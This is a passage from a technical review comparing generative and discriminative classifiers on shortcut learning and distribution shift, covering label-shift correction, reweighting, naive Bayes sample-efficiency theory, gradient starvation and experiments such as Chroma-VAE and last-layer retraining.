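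In one example from Puli and colleagues, the input is two noisy numbers, one centred on y − z and the other on y + z, where y is the label. Adding them cancels z. Puli and colleagues look for summaries of the input that, like this sum, leave z with nothing to add about the label when z and y are independent. They prove that the ideal classifier based on such a summary achieves at least as high a log-likelihood as one that ignores the input, however the link between z and y changes.

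### Label shift

A fixed p(x|y) is useful when only the prior changes. Under pure label shift, cows become rarer or more common, but each kind of animal looks the same as before and stands on the same mix of backgrounds. Schölkopf and colleagues show that one can then keep p(x|y) and replace the old prior with the new one, p′(y):

p′(y|x) = p(x|y) p′(y) / Σ_y′ p(x|y′) p′(y′)

In the first cow-and-camel example, switching to equal priors changed the answer from "cow" to "camel" in just this way, with no retraining.

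Unlabelled photos can sometimes reveal the new prior. In that example, 2% of cows and 90% of camels showed a hump. Suppose 46% of the photos in a new collection show one. The share of camels, q, must then satisfy 0.90q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.46, so q is 0.5. This works only if no two priors would produce the same distribution of inputs and p(x|y) has stayed the same. If the camels had stopped facing the camera, more humps would be visible and the calculation would overestimate the share of camels.

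A discriminative classifier can also use the new prior. One multiplies its p(y|x) by p′(y)/p(y) for each label and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the original p(y|x) was exact, this gives the same answer as the generative classifier. Neither correction solves the cows-on-beaches problem, because there p(z|y) changes.

### Models with a variable for the background or manipulation

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, add a variable m for manipulations of an image, such as shifting or rotating it. Another variable, written u here, covers remaining causes such as handwriting style. Their generative classifier, deep CAMA, uses this factorization:

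p(x,y,u,m) = p(m) p(u) p(y) p(x|y,u,m)

The model is trained on clean images with m set to zero. To classify a new image, it estimates m and u and uses Bayes' rule to compare the possible labels. It can also be fine-tuned on unlabelled, manipulated images by changing only the parts of the network that handle m, which leaves the parts that represent the digit and its style unchanged.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, deep CAMA without fine-tuning was only slightly more accurate than a discriminative network when the digits were shifted. Fine-tuning helped much more, even with 1% of the shifted images, and fine-tuning on horizontal shifts also improved accuracy on vertical ones. Under two kinds of adversarial attack, deep CAMA was already more accurate than the discriminative network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points.

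Much of the gain on shifted digits therefore came from adapting to the manipulated images, and the discriminative network did not adapt. The method also assumes that manipulations do not depend on the label, so it excludes cases where a background tends to appear with one kind of animal. The researchers had to supply the causal structure themselves. When they deliberately gave the model a partly wrong structure on synthetic data, its accuracy fell but stayed above the discriminative network's as long as the errors were not too severe.

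Liu and colleagues let their s and v be correlated during training, but at test time they can replace p(s,v) with p(s)p(v). This removes the correlation much as the 83% calculation does, except that the model has to learn what belongs to s and what to v. They trained the model on zeros shifted about five pixels one way and ones shifted about five pixels the other. On centred digits, a discriminative network scored 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. Their model scored 81.4% with the training prior and 82.6% with the independent one, so nearly all the gain came from modelling s and v separately. On seven categories of pictures in different styles, the version with the independent prior raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.6% on cartoons, but only from 88.1% to 88.6% on artworks.

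Their proof that a model can identify s from one training source assumes that s and v have no fixed relation. If, for example, every desk stands in an office and every bed in a bedroom, the data cannot show whether the label refers to the furniture or the room.

Puli and colleagues remove the correlation from the training data. One version of their method learns p(x|y,z) and generates images in which z is independent of the label. The other keeps the real images and weights each one by p(y)/p(y|z). In the example above, 10% of the animals on sand are cows, so a cow on sand gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a camel on sand 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The two groups then have equal total weight. Both versions then train a discriminative classifier, with a penalty on features that depend on z. The researchers have to supply z, but a rough stand-in can work. For birds and X-rays, they used the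 border of the image.

They then tested the classifiers on data with the correlation reversed.

| Task | Standard training | Generated images | Reweighted real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green digits | 10% | 68% | 75% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 66% | Not reported | 83% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 37% | 41% | 61% |

On the digits, 75% is the highest accuracy possible without using colour. Puli and colleagues left out the generative result for birds because classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps due to having only 3,510 training images. Reweighting did better on all three tasks. The benefit came from breaking the link between z and the label, which reweighting did more reliably than generating new images.

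Reweighting requires z to be known, so Wang and colleagues use a generative model to infer it from several training environments. They then fill each training batch with examples that have similar values of z but different labels. On coloured digits in ten classes, this raised a standard classifier's accuracy from 14% to 70%. On DomainBed, a benchmark of seven datasets, average accuracy rose from 66.6% to 68.2%, but almost three-quarters of that gain came from the benchmark's coloured-digit dataset. Colour is easy to infer, and the method helped much less on most of the photographic datasets.

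Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, compare an ordinary image generator with one that separates the factors. They note that a generator trained only on red zeros cannot produce green ones. Their own model uses separate networks for an object's shape, its texture and the background, and joins the results with a fixed formula:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

Here m is a mask marking the object's outline, f is its texture, b is the background, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Each network receives its own label, so the model can produce an ostrich with a strawberry's texture in front of a diving scene. Sauer and Geiger then train a discriminative classifier to recover the shape network's label.

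They tested this on three sets of digits whose colours or textures matched the label in training but were random at test time. An ordinary generator reproduced this correlation, so adding its images to the training data raised accuracy only from 35.9% to 40.7% on the easiest set and left it near 10%, the level of guessing, on the other two. Adding images with mixed factors raised accuracy to 95.1% on the easiest set and to 89.0% and 85.7% on the others.

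The effect was smaller on photographs. In a nine-class version of ImageNet, a standard network scored 86.2% when objects appeared on backgrounds typical of their class and 78.9% when the backgrounds were random. Training with mixed images changed these figures to 83.4% and 80.1%. The gap fell from 7.3 points to 3.3, mostly because the network became less accurate on typical backgrounds.

*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of causal generative models, criticises the method as computationally demanding and hard to generalise because it relies on BigGAN, a large image generator. Sauer and Geiger trained their model in 12 hours on one graphics card, but started from a BigGAN that had already trained for up to 48 hours on 512 processor cores. They also assumed in advance that each image contains one object in front of a background,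 and used a pretrained network to find that object. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for scenes with several objects and for medical images with no clear foreground.

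## When does generative training need less data, and what does a wrong model cost?

Generative and discriminative classifiers give the same probabilities, including those based on shortcuts, if the model family contains the true distribution, the training data are unlimited and training finds the best parameters. This holds only for inputs that the training source can produce. For other inputs, such as pictures from a camera with an unfamiliar kind of blur, the data alone don't determine either classifier's answer.

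Any difference on familiar inputs must therefore come from limited data, a training algorithm that fails to find the best parameters, or misspecification, where the model family does not contain the true distribution. Misspecification is easy to produce. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the example of two features that carry the same information. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a photo has a shape that favours "cow" by 5 to 1 and sand that favours "camel" by 3 to 1. The exact odds are 5 to 3 for "cow". Now record the sand twice, as ground colour and as ground texture. Naive Bayes treats the two as independent given the label, so it multiplies by 3 twice and predicts "camel" with odds of 9 to 5. More data will not correct this error. Logistic regression can give each copy half the weight and predict "cow".

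### When the model is right

Efron (1975) calculated what the generative assumption is worth when it is true. In this setting the inputs really do follow the Gaussian model that linear discriminant analysis assumes, so it and logistic regression both converge to the best possible classifier and only their speed differs. Each method's excess error, which is its error rate minus the lowest possible one, shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. The relative efficiency of logistic regression is the ratio of the two in the limit:

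efficiency = (expected excess error of discriminant analysis) / (expected excess error of logistic regression)

An efficiency of 0.5 means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples for the same accuracy. Efron's typical range was one half to two thirds. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reprint the figures for two equally common labels:

| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed, relative to discriminant analysis |
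|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.92 |

The gap widens as the classes move apart because more points lie far from the boundary. These points still help discriminant analysis estimate the class means, but they barely change the logistic regression fit, which already gives their labels a probability near 1.

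Discriminative methods also differ in efficiency, partly because of their loss functions. At a distance of 3, Lee and Wang calculate an efficiency of 0.54 for the support vector machine, which maximizes the margin between classes, and 0.68 for a version with a smoother loss function. The second figure is higher than logistic regression's.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Ng and Jordan dropped the assumption that the model is right. They compared naive Bayes and logistic regression, which both draw a linear boundary. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the linear boundary with the fewest errors (for the proof, Ng and Jordan assume that it minimises errors directly). Naive Bayes may converge to a worse one, so its limiting error is at least as high.

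Naive Bayes may approach its limit much sooner, however. Logistic regression needs a number of examples of order n, while under certain conditions naive Bayes needs only order log n. The reason is that naive Bayes learns by counting each feature separately:

1. Take one yes-or-no feature and k examples of one label. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that the observed frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²k).
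2. With two labels there are 2n such frequencies, so the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 4n exp(−2ε²k).
3. Setting this chance to δ and solving for k gives k = log(4n/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating every frequency to within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability takes about 1,800 examples of each label for 100 features and about 2,700 for 10,000 features. A hundredfold increase in features requires only about 50% more examples.

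Even if the estimated frequencies are accurate, their small errors could add up to a large one, because the classifier sums n log-ratios, one per feature. Ng and Jordan therefore need conditions that usually keep the total far from zero, where the predicted label changes. No label and no feature value may be too rare. A fixed share of the features must differ between the labels by some minimum amount, so that the expected total grows in proportion to n. The variance of the total must grow more slowly than n², which is true if the features are independent given the label and can be true if they are moderately dependent. The result can therefore hold even if the independence assumption is wrong, but it does not cover problems where only a few of many features matter.

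According to the theory, naive Bayes should do better on small training sets, and logistic regression should overtake it on larger ones. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 datasets from the public UC Irvine repository, averaging results across 1,000 random splits of each, and mostly found the predicted pattern. Where logistic regression did not catch up, they suspected that the dataset was too small for it to do so.

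### A generative objective or a simpler model?

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, doubt that the two regimes are reliable. By their count, six of the 15 datasets in the original experiments did not show logistic regression ahead in the end. They also object to comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression, because only naive Bayes assumes independent features, so the comparison changes both the objective and the assumptions. Discriminant analysis that models the correlations between features is a fairer comparison for logistic regression.

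In their runs on the same datasets, they found two regimes on all eight continuous datasets when discriminant analysis ignored correlations between features, and on six of the eight when it modelled them. Naive Bayes and logistic regression showed the pattern on only three of the seven discrete datasets. Discriminant analysis with correlations did better than logistic regression on small training sets and about as well on large ones, even though statistical tests rejected the Gaussian assumption for most features. But this version cannot have the logarithmic advantage, because, as Ng and Jordan point out, its estimated covariance matrix is singular until the number of examples is of order n.

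Xue and Titterington also simulated 16 datasets with two features each. When the data matched the assumptions of discriminant analysis, it did better than logistic regression at every training size. When the data violated the assumptions badly, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing sign that discriminant analysis learned faster. A crossover between these two methods therefore seems to need a generative model that is only moderately wrong. Crossovers may also occur between two discriminative methods. Xue and Titterington cite an earlier study in which logistic regression did better on small training sets and decision trees did better on large ones.

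Liang and Jordan, in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, describe a general trade-off: modelling more of the data tends to reduce variance but makes the result more sensitive to misspecification. Lee and Wang's breakdown of the excess error shows where that sensitivity enters. Let R(m) be a method's error rate after m examples, R(∞) its limit, R(F) the lowest error rate in the model family and R* the lowest possible for any classifier:

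R(m) − R* = [R(m) − R(∞)] + [R(∞) − R(F)] + [R(F) − R*]

The first bracket is the error from limited data, and the last is the error from a family that is too restrictive. The middle bracket measures how far the classifier a method approaches with unlimited data falls short of the best one in its family. When naive Bayes counts the sand twice, the error belongs in the middle bracket, because better weights were available. *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers* (2018) notes that maximum-likelihood training of a misspecified generative model can fall short in this way even when the family contains the ideal decision rule.

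The cause is the extra term, log p(x), in the generative objective. If no setting of the parameters maximizes both log p(x) and log p(y|x), the best total may come from modeling the inputs better and the labels worse. In image classification, a label from 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits of information, while 256 image tokens from a codebook of 16,384 can carry up to 3,584. A small relative improvement in modeling the image can therefore raise the objective more than predicting the label perfectly would.

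### Naive Bayes on pretrained features

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found a use for naive Bayes on features from pretrained networks, though few people would run it on raw pixels today. Engineers often freeze such a network and train only a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, on its features. Zheng and colleagues asked whether naive Bayes would need less data than logistic regression.

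They extend the theory from two classes to any fixed number K. They also analyse logistic regression with the loss that people actually minimise, rather than assuming that training minimises errors directly. This requires a way to convert excess loss into excess error. Leaving out a correction for the limits of linear classifiers, their bound is:

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss)

A loss within 0.005 of the best thus guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best. The sample sizes are still of order log n for naive Bayes and order n for logistic regression, provided a linear classifier on these features can come close to the best possible loss.

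Zheng and colleagues then tested seven pretrained vision models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, drawing five random training sets at each size. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in all 14 settings. The two regimes appeared in only half of the experiments, so naive Bayes often converged faster without being more accurate on small training sets.

Most of the cases with two regimes involved networks trained on labels or captions rather than on images alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such networks produce features that vary more within a class and separate the classes better. Their measurements only partly fit this explanation. The two models with the highest minimum variance within classes were trained on images alone, and one of the label-trained models separated the classes less well than three of the four image-only models.

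These classifiers are generative only in their last step, where they model the network's features rather than the image. If those features encode the sand but not the hump, naive Bayes cannot recover the hump.

### Transformers trained on text

Kasa and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They trained every model from scratch on nine datasets of news, reviews and social media posts, using between 128 and 4,096 examples or the full training set, which ranged from 6,920 to 120,000. With three model sizes and three random seeds, this came to 2,835 runs. They compared five classifiers:

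- An encoder, the discriminative classifier, reads the whole text and outputs label probabilities.
- An autoregressive model with the label first scores the text under each label.
- An autoregressive model with the label last predicts the label after reading the text, which makes it pseudo-generative.
- A masked language model trains by filling in tokens hidden at random, 15% at a time. To classify, it fills in a blank after the words "The label is".
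- A discrete diffusion model trains by restoring texts with anything from a few to all of their tokens masked, and classifies by filling in the same kind of blank.

Kasa and colleagues call the diffusion model generative, but only the label-first autoregressive model classifies by comparing p(x|y) across labels.

They scored the models by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each class. The ranking depended on model size as well as on the amount of data:

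| Layers | Few labelled examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All close to random | Encoder best |
| 6 | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 | Autoregressive (label first) and diffusion ahead of encoder | Masked model best |

Kasa and colleagues plot a learning curve for each dataset rather than giving a single sample size at which discriminative training overtakes generative training. The six-layer encoder and diffusion model follow the classical pattern, in which the generative model leads when data is scarce. The one-layer models show no early generative advantage, perhaps because a model that small cannot both describe the text and predict the label. Putting the label before the text generally gave higher and more stable scores with little data, but putting it last worked better with a lot of data.

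The 12-layer masked model's success contradicts the expectation that a purely discriminative model performs better once data is plentiful. Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in text acts like pretraining. Training time may also have contributed, since the masked model trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and the encoder for 30. Model size is a less likely reason, because enlarging the encoder to match the diffusion model made no difference.

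To measure robustness to noise, they corrupted the test texts until each model's score fell by 10%. The 12-layer models trained on full data tolerated these shares of corrupted tokens:

| Classifier | Tokens deleted | Tokens replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Masked | 34.4% | 31.1% |
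| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The diffusion model tolerated the most noise, probably because it had trained on heavily masked text. The label-first autoregressive model tolerated less than the encoder, so modelling the whole text was not enough to make a classifier robust to noise. But with six layers, the encoder did better than the diffusion model on replaced tokens, at 37.8% against 34.4%.

The encoder was also better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, the 12-layer encoder was well calibrated at every sample size, while the masked model needed a lot of data to match it. With little data, the label-first autoregressive model was better calibrated than the label-last one on seven of the nine datasets. The diffusion model could not be included in this comparison because its masking process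 gave only yes-or-no outputs.

### Sample efficiency under shift

All of these theorems and experiments assume that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A classifier that needs less data gets close to the predictions it would make with unlimited data sooner, and those predictions rely on any shortcut that works in the training data. For the cow-like shape on sand, the exact probability of "cow" under the training correlation was 36%, so a classifier that reaches 36% after 200 photos rather than 2,000 makes the same mistake with less data.

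Under subpopulation shift, sample efficiency might still help, because the training data contains a few examples of each rare group. In Waterbirds, for example, a method that learns more from the 56 training images of waterbirds on land could do better on that group. The theorems do not guarantee this, because they bound only the average error, which can be low even when the error on a rare group is high. Under domain shift, the bounds do not apply.

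A classifier that learns more from the same data may be more accurate on both in-distribution and shifted inputs. If these gains follow the usual trend, its effective robustness is zero. Li and colleagues found this pattern on some benchmarks. On others, their generative classifiers were more accurate on shifted inputs but not on in-distribution ones, which better sample efficiency alone would not explain.

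## Does having to model every feature prevent shortcut learning?

Li and colleagues' argument rests on the idea that a discriminative model has little left to learn from once a shortcut fits most of its training examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this problem gradient starvation, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

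### How an easy feature starves the others

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A discriminative classifier usually minimises cross-entropy, which is −log p for each example, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, let f be the log-odds of the correct one, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Then:

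d(−log p)/df = −(1 − p)

Every weight's update is therefore proportional to 1 − p. At the start of training, p and this factor are both about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised p to 0.99 on an example, the factor is 0.01, and that example updates the weights of all its other features only a fiftieth as much as it did at the start.

Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model computes the log-odds by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Shape has the value 1 or −1, and background has the value 3 or −3 because it fills more of the picture. Both weights start at zero. The background's weight grows three times as fast as the shape's, and the model multiplies it by a value three times as large, so the background's contribution grows nine times as fast. The table compares this model with one that receives only shape, after the same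 amount of training.

| | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of shape to the log-odds | 4.60 | 0.69 |
| Contribution of background | None | 6.24 |
| Probability of the correct label, usual background | 99% | 99.9% |
| Probability of the correct label, opposite background | 99% | 0.4% |

Shape predicts the label perfectly in both cases, but the second model learns less than a sixth as much from it.

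Pezeshki and colleagues define feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two partly overlap in the training examples. The proof covers two features and two labels, in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights.

Pezeshki and colleagues also propose spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large log-odds. This discourages the network from becoming very confident because of one feature. They tested it on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reversed at test time. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The network had still learned the colours, since it scored only 9.4% when colour was all it could see, but it had learned the shapes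 too. They tuned the penalty on the test environment, so 68.4% is probably optimistic. Still, the experiment shows that a discriminative model can learn more than the shortcut if its loss discourages overconfidence.

### Gradients on CivilComments

A shortcut alone cannot bring the generative loss, −log p(x|y), close to its minimum. If a model of camel photos captures only the sand, it assigns low probability to the camel's pixels, and those pixels keep producing a gradient.

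Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity. Their minority group was toxic comments about Black people. They averaged the size of each comment's gradient within the majority and minority groups. In the discriminative model, the majority gradient quickly vanished, while the minority gradient started high and eventually decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and both rose slightly during training.

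The discriminative result fits gradient starvation. Li and colleagues note that the generative gradient does not fall to zero, because a model can always raise the likelihood of a single text. But some of that gradient may come from names, spelling or word order that have nothing to do with toxicity, rather than from core features.

Nor does a vanishing majority gradient always do harm. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. They counted how many of 30 runs ever reached perfect accuracy on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer:

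| Training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

At 90%, the networks quickly learned the shortcut, and the gradients from the examples it fitted shrank. By the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was about 9 times as large as the gradient from those examples in the one-layer networks, and 17 times as large in the two-layer ones. Chou and Hoang suggest that this imbalance pushed the larger networks towards the true rule, though they did not test this directly. On one of their four tasks, adding a second layer hurt instead of helping.

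### Putting the label first or last

A second experiment by Li and colleagues isolates the training objective better. They trained autoregressive models on CivilComments in three ways:

| What the model learns | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label given the text, p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label, p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text given the label, p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

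The discriminative and generative models had the same architecture and number of parameters, so neither of these factors can explain the difference in worst-group accuracy. The middle row also shows that the difference can't be explained just by the model learning better features when it is trained to predict text.

This result counts against the simplest version of Li and colleagues' argument, because it shows that having to model the whole input is not enough to prevent a shortcut. The middle, pseudo-generative model has to predict every word of the comment, just as the generative model does. If its two terms have equal weight, it even has the same objective apart from the prior, because p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

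The models differ in where the label appears. If it comes after the text, a model can learn to predict the text without it, then use a shortcut to predict the label. If it comes first, the model has to learn how the label changes the probability of each word, and it classifies by adding up all those changes.

The generative model's gain came with an 11.6-point loss in in-distribution accuracy. The gain was also measured on only one dataset. In noise tests by Kasa and colleagues, by contrast, the encoder did better than the label-first model.

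The comparison is less controlled for images, where the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size is unlikely to explain the difference in results, but the architectures also differed.

### Learning a feature and using it

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that discriminative networks that rely on shortcuts often learn the core features too, so starvation is not the whole problem. They trained a network on Waterbirds, then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network could therefore recognise the birds well, but the original backgrounds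 had often changed its predictions in the worst group.

That network had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small network from scratch on images with two halves. The top half was a 0 or a 1 and matched the label in every training image. The bottom half also matched the label but was harder to recognise. When the halves disagreed at test time, the network relied on the top one and scored 0% in its worst group. Yet a logistic regression on the network's internal features could identify the bottom half accurately when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, though less accurately when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Starvation may therefore matter more when the core feature is much harder to recognise than the shortcut.

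One remedy is to retrain only the network's last layer, on a small set of images in which the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used this method to compare standard training with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Group DRO's original advantage therefore came from weighting the features better rather than learning better ones. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested retraining on medical data and found that the classifiers could still rely on spurious attributes.

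Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, explain how a model can weight features badly without gradient starvation. In their linear example, a model relied on the shortcut even though another feature predicted the label perfectly. Its training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled. They attribute this to cross-entropy training's tendency to find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A shortcut with large values can widen that margin, and the model can memorise the few examples where the shortcut fails.

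*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained with and without a shortcut in the data to find where in a network shortcut learning arises. It estimates how the error would change if some layers had been trained on the other network's data. This distinguishes networks that have lost the core feature from those that still have it but underuse it.

The question of weighting also applies to generative classifiers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that learns both kinds of feature may not use them equally, and they study the weights in simple Gaussian data. They also suggest generating images to check what a model has learned. During training on CelebA, the sample from one fixed starting noise eventually became a blond man, which is rare in that dataset. They take this as a sign that the model had weakened the link between hair colour and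 gender. But this is only one sample, and a model that can generate blond men may still use gender to classify hair.

### Detail unrelated to the label

Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, compared what classifiers and diffusion networks learn from inputs made of two patches. One contained a pattern determined by the label, and the other contained random noise. A classifier could fit its training examples by learning the pattern or by memorising the noise. Which one it learned depended on the number of examples n and the signal-to-noise ratio:

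SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

Here ‖μ‖ is the strength of the pattern, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of dimensions. The classifier learned almost only the pattern when n × SNR² was above a certain constant, and almost only the noise when n × SNR² was below a smaller constant. A diffusion network learned both, in a ratio proportional to n × SNR².

Han and colleagues found a similar contrast with 100 handwritten zeros and ones, each next to a patch of noise. The classifier mostly learned the noise when the digits were faint and the digits when they were clearer, while the diffusion network learned both in each case. So when the digits were clearer, the classifier was better at ignoring the noise. Han and colleagues connect these results to shortcut learning, but their noise is independent of the label, so it is not a spurious attribute. They also did not use the diffusion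 network to classify.

The order in which a model learns features matters too. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) found that autoencoders, which compress images and then reconstruct them, first learned the patterns that account for most of the variation in the pixels. They learned the features most useful for recognising objects last, and these account for little of that variation. If diffusion models learn in a similar order, one that stops training early could model the scenery much better than the animal.

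Recent studies find that diffusion models encode a broad mix of features. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) examined networks trained to remove noise without labels and found that images with similar internal representations shared both overall layout and fine details. *Gen4U* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal features of large video generators and found information about appearance, motion and meaning. The generators' training with text descriptions may have contributed. Neither finding shows that a likelihood comparison would favour the object over its background.

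### Separating out the shortcut

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether generative models avoid shortcuts in *Chroma-VAE*. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They added a small blue patch to 90% of the blond training images and to none of the others, then moved the patch at test time.

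| Classifier | Patch on blond images | No patch | Patch on non-blond images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| VAE with a classifier on its latent vector | 99.7% | 89.5% | 4.7% |
| Class-conditional VAE | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |

The class-conditional VAE is a generative classifier in the strict sense, and it did worst when the patch moved. Its score of 61.2% without patches suggests that it was also a poor model of faces. A better model would help with blond people who lack the patch, but not with dark-haired people who have it. Training included no images of dark-haired people with the patch, so even an exact p(x|y) would give such an image zero likelihood under "not blond".

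Chroma-VAE makes use of the fact that a shortcut often takes little information to encode:

1. Divide the latent vector into two parts, z₁ and z₂. Train the decoder to reconstruct the image from both parts, and a classifier to predict the label from z₁ alone.
2. The classifier's loss pushes the shortcut into z₁. The decoder still needs the rest of the image, so most of that goes into z₂.
3. Freeze the encoder, discard the first classifier and train a new one on z₂.

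On coloured digits with the correlation reversed, this method raised accuracy from 13.2% for an ordinary VAE classifier to 72.4%, close to the 75% possible without colour. The final classifier is discriminative, but the generative part helps by preserving information that a classifier trained only on labels might discard.

On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% for a standard network to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the VAE's imperfect model of X-rays. They also expect difficulty with shortcuts that contain a lot of information, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The method also assumes that the spurious feature is the easiest to encode. If the core feature were easier, it would go into z₁ and the final classifier would lose it.

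## Which features do the two kinds of classifier weight in simple Gaussian data?

A model can learn both the core feature and the shortcut and still give the shortcut too much weight. These weights are hard to read in a large neural network, but a linear classifier has just one for each feature. Li and colleagues therefore compared generative and discriminative training in linear classifiers, using artificial data so that they could vary the shortcut.

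### The test bed

The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each example has d features:

- The core feature has a Gaussian distribution with mean y and standard deviation s, written N(y, s²).
- The spurious feature equals yB with probability 0.9 and −yB with probability 0.1.
- The other d − 2 features are Gaussian noise with mean zero and no relation to the label.

In the cow-and-camel example, the core feature would be the animal's shape, and the spurious feature would be the grass or sand in the background. The constant B sets how prominent the background is. The background matches the label in the majority group, which makes up 90% of the examples, but not in the minority group. With s = 0.15, the sign of the core feature almost always gives the right label, because an error requires a value 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. A classifier could therefore be nearly perfect without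 using the spurious feature.

The design combines two earlier ones. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features, all Gaussian. The two-valued shortcut comes from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur wanted a task so easy that a classifier's failure would need explaining.

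### Why logistic regression takes the shortcut

When a linear boundary can separate the training examples, logistic regression trained by gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin, y(w·x), of at least 1.

If the only features were the shortcut and a core feature exactly equal to the label, the max-margin classifier would ignore the shortcut. Noise features change this because they let the classifier memorise individual examples. With a thousand noise features, each training example has a noise pattern that barely overlaps with any other example's. Adding a small multiple of that pattern to the weights corrects the classifier's output on that example and barely changes its output on the others.

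Sagawa and colleagues argue that the max-margin classifier prefers whichever feature leaves the least to memorise. Some invented numbers show how. Take 100 training examples, ten of them in the minority group, with B = 5 and 1,024 noise features of variance 0.36. The squared length of a noise pattern is then about 369. If the core feature is exactly ±1 and the noise patterns do not overlap, the options cost this much:

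| How the classifier fits the 100 examples | Squared length of the weights |
|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 1.00 |
| Memorising every example | 0.27 |
| Shortcut, plus memorising the ten exceptions | 0.15 |
| Best mixture of all three | 0.11 |

The shortcut's values are large, so a weight of 1/5 is enough for a margin of 1 and adds only 0.04 to the squared norm of the weights. That weight also gives each exception a margin of −1, so memorisation has to add 2, which increases the squared norm by 4/369 per exception. In the mixture with the smallest squared norm, the shortcut contributes 0.62 to a new example's score and the core feature contributes 0.11. The classifier fits all the training examples but gets nearly every new minority example wrong.

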